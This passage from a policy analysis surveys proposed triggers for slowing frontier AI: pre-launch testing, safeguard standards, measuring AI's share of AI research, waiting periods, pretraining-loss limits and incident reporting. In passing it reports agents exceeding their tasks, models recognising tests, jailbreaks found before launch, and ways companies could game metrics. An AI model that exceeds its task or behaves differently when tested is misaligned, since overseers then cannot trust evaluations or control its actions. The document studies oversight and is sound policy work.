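After the US order, a member of the House of Lords said that the institute had found ways around the safeguards of Fable 5 and Mythos before launch, and that Anthropic had released the model regardless, according to Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence*. The member asked for a statutory power to delay or prevent such launches. The minister confirmed that the institute had tested both models before launch. Finding a jailbreak is not by itself a reason to block a model, but if the institute did find something intolerable, it could only ask the company to wait.

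Irreversible release is the hardest gap to close with national law. The committee points out that most of the leading models come from American and Chinese firms, which are outside Britain's jurisdiction. Parliament could forbid a company to offer a model in Britain, but it couldn't stop a foreign developer from publishing weights that people in Britain then download. This is one reason the committee wants international cooperation, including a convention on AI safety, as well as new domestic law.

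The government had taken a more relaxed view two months earlier. In *Artificial intelligence update*, a September statement to Parliament, AI minister Narayan (2026) listed £115 million for AI biosecurity and for responding to incidents with AI agents, along with a bill to strengthen the cyber defences of critical services. Narayan said that existing best practice and thorough monitoring would almost certainly have prevented the summer's incidents, in which agents exceeded their tasks, but acknowledged that these happened even though the affected organisations had all met the security standards where they operated.

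By 30 November, the government's position had shifted. The Prime Minister, Andy Burnham, told MPs that the National Cyber Security Centre had received more reports of AI-assisted attacks that month than in the previous six months combined. He also quoted a letter from the AI Security Institute, which warned that capabilities could outpace people's ability to oversee and control them, but stressed its uncertainty. *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026), a transcript, shows that he proposed four principles: human control, transparency about risks and incidents, independent checks on developers, and directing AI towards good uses. He said people at the leading companies had told him intervention was needed. Liam Byrne, who chairs the Commons committee, welcomed the principles as close to the committee's own, but they give the institute no new powers.

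## What monitoring could trigger on before superintelligence

In 2026, governments and companies mostly improvised when a result alarmed them. Several published proposals would instead set the response in advance and tie it to a measurement. The table groups these proposals by the kind of measurement they use. Its estimates of how early each would give warning are rough, since there is little experience with most of these triggers.

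| What it watches | Measure | Proposed action | How early it would warn | How it could fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capability | Tests of a finished model | Hold back release or add safeguards | Shortly before release | Weak elicitation; models that recognise tests |
| Safeguard strength | Jailbreak tests and security reviews | Delay training, or refuse to buy the model | Before release, or even before training | Developers repair only what the test covers |
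| Gap between the two | A capability threshold paired with a required level of safety | Block training or use | Before training, if developers can predict capability | Disputes over whether safety has improved enough |
| AI's share of AI research | Share of the work AI leads, or how much it speeds research up | Limit autonomous research; impose waiting periods | Before the capabilities that faster research would produce | Companies define the categories and rate themselves |
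| Speed of progress | How well a model predicts text early in training | Stop at a shared limit | Before the later stages of training | Gains from later training; manipulated scores |
| Incidents | Reports of harm and near misses | Disclose, investigate and contain | Only after something has gone wrong | Unnoticed or unreported cases |

### Dangerous capabilities and safeguards

Most existing triggers, such as the High level in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, depend on what a finished model can do. Microsoft, in *AI Safety Can’t Wait* (2026), wants governments to test the most advanced models themselves before release, and wants the law to make this mandatory, whereas the current American process is voluntary. Governments would also set safety and robustness standards, and test results would inform decisions about which models could be released and with what safeguards.

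Microsoft also calls for an evidence-based debate about whether to put the most dangerous capabilities off-limits. It wants legislatures to give governments the necessary powers in advance. A government would first demand information, tests and safeguards, and could then restrict access to computing power or take stronger public control. Microsoft sells computing power, so the proposal could cost it money. But Microsoft also wants governments to build on standards that industry is already developing, which would give companies like it a large influence on the rules.

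Mandatory testing would give Britain's AI Security Institute the guaranteed access it now lacks, but it would not settle which result should stop a release. It would also come late, because a developer may have used a model internally for weeks or months before releasing it. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposes requiring companies to assess the risks each time they begin training a new frontier model or using one internally.

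A trigger can depend on safeguards instead. FAR.AI suggested that governments require its Minimal Standard when they buy AI systems. In November 2026, Anthropic put off training its next model because its security and alignment (how reliably a model's aims match what people intend) fell short of a new standard. A trigger like this can go off before anyone knows how capable the next model will be. But a developer may pass by fixing only the weaknesses the test checks for, and safeguards that stop every known jailbreak may still fail against a new one.

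Amodei would also let governments block the training or use of models that reach certain capability thresholds before safety and security have improved to match. This proposal resembles the paired indicators that Stelling and colleagues recommended to companies. Deciding whether safety has improved enough is difficult. Amodei wants a well-defined administrative process to prevent arbitrary or secret decisions. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, supports giving governments this power. But Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, expects these judgements to be contested under any process, because the science of risk assessment is too immature to settle them. The group would rather limit the computing power that companies spend on AI research, which is easier to measure.

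### Why automated research matters most for timing

All these triggers depend on people having time to act between a warning and the next dangerous capability. AI that does AI research could shorten that time. Suppose a model crosses an early-warning threshold when the next, much more dangerous capability is 12 months away at today's pace. If AI makes research twice as fast, governments would have six months to act.

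The time shrinks further if research keeps speeding up. Suppose its speed starts at today's level and doubles every three months. The first three months bring three months' worth of progress, and the next three bring six. The remaining three months' worth of the year's progress takes about three weeks, so governments have less than seven months to respond. More than two-thirds of the progress comes in the second half of that period.

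The extreme case is recursive self-improvement, in which AI models build their own successors with little or no human involvement. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, argues in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) that developers must not allow this without human oversight, because they are still uncertain about alignment.

Automated research is worth monitoring even for people who care only about weapons or cyberattacks. If research speeds up, dangerous capabilities may arrive sooner than past trends suggest, including ones that nobody has a test for.

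#### Measuring the share of research that AI does

The simplest measure is how much code AI writes. In June 2026, Anthropic disclosed that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code merged into its codebase, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic warns Claude AI is building itself faster than expected*. That figure can easily mislead. If AI does a share f of the work instantly and the rest takes as long as before, then:

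speed-up = 1 / (1 − f)

If research consisted entirely of writing code, an f of 0.80 would make it five times as fast. In August, however, Anthropic said that AI had significantly sped up its research but had not yet doubled its speed (Benzinga, *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs*, 2026). Researchers probably spend much of their time on other things, such as deciding what to try and waiting for experiments to finish.

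The doubling that Anthropic used as a reference point in its August 2026 risk report is a better indicator than the share of code, because it directly affects how much time a warning gives. But it is harder to measure, since nobody can observe how fast the same company would have moved without AI.

Anthropic also estimated that Claude led 26% of its AI research and development work in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. By the formula above, doing 26% of the work instantly would make research about 1.35 times as fast, and doubling the speed would require doing 50% instantly. This is consistent with Anthropic's view that its research speed had not doubled, but the comparison is rough because Claude also helps with work that people lead, and the work it leads isn't instant.

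The speed of the rise matters more than the exact figure. A company that checked twice a year could have seen less than 1% at one review and 26% at the next. The estimate also depends on ratings by Anthropic's own models and on how someone defines leading a piece of work. If a law capped this share, a company could stay under the cap by putting a person nominally in charge of each project.

#### Checking the companies' figures

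Tests of research tasks would be more objective, but many are now too easy for models. Anthropic's August report kept the risk from automated research at "low", but with less confidence than before, according to a blog post on the report, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). Anthropic's best task-based tests had become too easy.

In its February report, Anthropic based its argument about the risk of Claude Opus 4.6 automating research partly on a survey of how people used the model. METR judged in its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. The survey had problems with its sample size, the detail of its questions and its framing. METR's previous research had also shown that people struggle to answer such questions accurately.

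METR later got much better access, which it described in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). It could freely share its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying the details could help other developers move faster. That reason is sensible, but a government that wanted to base a trigger on such evidence would need its own access to it. Even with access, METR and Anthropic's researchers were very unsure how to interpret what they saw.

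Faster progress can also have causes other than automation, as the blogger nostalgebraist argues in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*. OpenAI's progress on a general index roughly doubled in speed in 2024, around the arrival of reasoning models, and Anthropic's did the same in late 2025. If coding agents had caused the second speed-up, one might expect OpenAI to have sped up twice, but each company did so only once. Anthropic may simply have benefited from reasoning training later. This explanation is plausible, though the data are sparse, and it is a good reason not to treat every speed-up as evidence that AI is improving itself.

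### Waiting periods

Some proposals would slow automated research without first measuring exactly how much of it AI does. Amodei suggests a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days, during which a company could not use a significantly more capable model to improve future frontier models. A qualified agency could lengthen the wait substantially. Microsoft proposes safeguards and limits that become stronger as research becomes more autonomous, capable and risky. Both proposals would still allow people to do research with AI's help.

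A waiting period is fairly easy to understand, and inspectors inside the company could probably check it. But the phrase "significantly greater capabilities" leaves room for evasion. A company could release ten small internal updates, none of which counts as significant, and end up with a much better research model without ever waiting.

Anthropic has delayed pretraining, the first and usually largest stage of training, by at least six weeks for its next model, according to *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026). Amodei, the CEO, announced the delay in a November essay, which he presented as the second part of a September essay calling for slower AI development. As an experiment, the company will also wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research on capabilities.

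The AI Futures Project estimated what these measures and Amodei's longer waiting period would achieve:

| Measure | Median delay the group projects |
|---|---|
| Pretraining delay of six weeks | Dangerous capabilities arrive 2–3 days later |
| Wait of 14 days, throughout the period of rapid progress | Full automation of AI research arrives about 2 weeks later; automation of nearly all white-collar work, about 4 weeks later |
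| Wait of 60–90 days, from January 2027 | Full automation of AI research arrives about 2 months later; automation of nearly all white-collar work, about 3.5–5 months later |

The six-week delay gains little time in this projection because staff can keep looking for better training methods and use them when the postponed run begins, so the company recovers most of what it lost. The 14-day wait, by contrast, slows the research itself and applies to each new model.

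These numbers come from a forecasting model, and the group stresses they are medians of wide distributions. Lifland thinks two to three days is a slight underestimate. The projection for the longest wait also generously assumes that the wait would apply to every small improvement, with no loophole for small updates. But the ranking of the measures is more believable than the exact figures, because it follows from whether research stops or continues under each one.

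Anthropic wanted to do more than buy time for the world. In a passage quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), Amodei explains that the company mainly wanted time to improve the security of its model weights and the quality of its alignment. No incident had prompted the decision. If the security work succeeds, the delay could be worthwhile even if dangerous capabilities arrive no later than they otherwise would have. Even a short delay can matter when a developer has a specific problem to fix. For example, OpenAI took about a week to fix the missing refusals that SecureBio found in GPT-6.2 Astra.

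Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. That fairly describes the setback to Anthropic, but it is a poor measure of how much longer everyone else has to prepare, because the other developers did not stop.

### Pretraining loss as a speed limit

A more ambitious proposal came from Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026). During pretraining, a model learns to predict what comes next in a text. Its loss measures how badly it predicts text that it has not seen:

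loss = −(1/N) × Σ log p

Here N is the number of tokens, and p is the probability the model gave to each actual next token. A model that was always certain and always right would have a loss of zero. Loss is the logarithm of perplexity, which expresses the same result on a different scale.

Pachocki wants developers to agree on common limits, based on perplexity and other measurements. They would not cross a limit until people could understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough to meet a stated milestone. Such a limit could work early because developers can measure loss before the later training that teaches a model to solve problems and act as an assistant. Kaplan says loss can help forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining.

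#### The break in February 2026

OpenAI published loss figures for 13 models, going back to GPT-3.5, on code from its own codebase. METR's researchers fitted two straight lines to these figures in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026). Loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until a break in February 2026, and by about 0.156 a year after it, roughly seven times as fast. A reduction that takes nine months at the new rate would take more than five years at the old one.

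If a speed trigger had existed, this break would probably have set it off, but it's less clear that it should have. The LessWrong user gw argues in *gw's Shortform* (2026) that most of the jump has an ordinary explanation: OpenAI had struggled to scale up pretraining for two years, then fixed the problem and applied two years of accumulated human research at once, with plenty of unused computing power available. If so, AI need not have contributed much, and the fast decline may not last. The timing fits this explanation, though gw doesn't claim it is definitely right.

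The measurement may also be partly at fault. Mowshowitz (2026) relays the philosopher Toby Ord's concern, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, that the graph's shape could be an artefact. Mowshowitz doubts this, but notes that OpenAI admits its test set is small.

Other measures of speed don't show the same break. According to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), OpenAI's loss data break from the trend while two indices of general capability don't, and METR hypothesizes that this is because models differ in how well they use additional output tokens. Similarly, in Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated*, three of four measures showed the speed-up that came with reasoning models. The fourth did not, perhaps because that test gives models only five attempts and no outside tools. Whether a government's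 trigger is met could easily depend on which measure it chose.

#### What a limit on loss would miss

Pretraining loss doesn't reflect anything that happens after pretraining. GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same pretraining loss but capability scores of 127 and 149 (Lorica, 2026, *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*). Much of the difference came from reinforcement learning, a later stage in which a model learns from the results of its own attempts. A limit on pretraining loss would therefore not have distinguished between the two models.

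It would also encourage companies to put more effort into reinforcement learning, which has alignment problems of its own. Ivanov tried to estimate how much progress would remain in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*. He took 19 open-weight reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026 and predicted each one's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index from its loss and release date. At a fixed loss, scores rose by 6.9 points a year, compared with 13.3 for the best open-weight models overall:

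6.9 / 13.3 ≈ 52%

Ivanov says it is uncertain whether the result carries over to closed models. If it does, a limit on loss could at most roughly halve the speed of progress, with a confidence interval of 35% to 75% of the current speed. The effect could be smaller, because companies would move staff and computing power into other methods. Halving the speed would still double the time between a warning and the next capability.

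Companies could also game the measure. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) describes a model that never produces the letter Z. It gives every token containing a Z a probability of zero, so its loss is infinite, yet it could be extremely capable. Auditors would notice this trick, but they might miss subtler ones. It can also be unclear what counts as a trick, for example when a company changes how it splits text into tokens or trains the model to predict several tokens at once.

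Companies under a limit could also keep discovering better training methods without using them. Someone might steal these methods, or the companies could apply them all at once when the limit ended. Larsen and colleagues still think the proposal would do more good than harm, provided a reasonable third party judged compliance. They would like it much better if it also restricted the build-up of unused methods. They also warn that a limit on loss could come too late, because existing pretrained models may already be good enough for later training to produce an AI that outperforms human AI researchers.

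### Incidents

Incident triggers respond to real events, so people can't dismiss them as products of an artificial test. Amodei wants companies to disclose serious incidents involving their models. Microsoft distinguishes mandatory reports of defined critical incidents from protected sharing of near misses and warning signs, and wants governments and companies to rehearse their response. California and the EU already require some notice of serious incidents.

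AISI paused its riskiest tests after its July incident without first needing agreement on a capability score. But the response depended on someone noticing the incident, and Anthropic's missing biology classifiers went unnoticed for eleven months.

The number of incident reports is a poor trigger by itself. It can rise because AI systems behave worse, because more people use them, or because companies get better at detecting incidents. A company can also keep its count down by looking less carefully or by classifying serious incidents as near misses.

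For the worst harms, a trigger that depends on an incident comes too late. *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event* (Casper, Kamachee and colleagues, 2026) studies how mistakes by developers, distributors and governments could contribute to a first major attack, and makes nine falsifiable predictions about how it might occur. Such work may help people recognise warning signs beforehand. An attack could confirm the predictions only after people had been hurt, so near misses are more valuable triggers than attacks.

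### Acting sooner, or on better evidence

Some researchers think the existing evidence is enough to act on. The AI Futures Project wants to pause AI research and development as soon as possible, then try to negotiate an international slowdown with China. If negotiations failed and China seemed determined to race, the United States would resume as slowly as it could without losing. Larsen and colleagues argue that alignment, security and society's readiness for recursive self-improvement are all inadequate now, which would make waiting for another threshold mainly a waste of time.

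Amodei rejects a general pause as infeasible and undesirable. He thinks it would let authoritarian states build powerful AI first and would give up great benefits. He also believes companies can build AI safely, and says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complains that Amodei asserts this optimism more than he argues for it.

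The two sides disagree mainly about how long it will take to make very capable AI safe. If a few extra months are enough, waiting periods and training delays could make a real difference. Lifland thinks it will take many years. The American lead over China is much shorter than that, so he concludes that no country can slow down long enough on its own. In that case, a 14-day wait is useful mostly as practice for a longer one.

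Other experts emphasise how little anyone can measure. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, which had more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, warns that capabilities are rising faster than the ability to measure and manage risks (Casper and Mindermann, 2026). It lists practical thresholds for unacceptable biological and chemical risk among the things that still need research. A threshold written into law today might therefore be too high or too low.

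But a trigger can come too late as well as too early, so poor measurements aren't a clear reason to wait. The amount of evidence a trigger requires should depend on the action it sets off. If a 14-day wait proves unnecessary, a company loses two weeks of using one model for research. A mistaken general pause would do far more harm, and so would a missed warning before a catastrophe. Microsoft's graduated measures start with demands for information and testing, so they at least let a government act on weak evidence without taking its most drastic step first.
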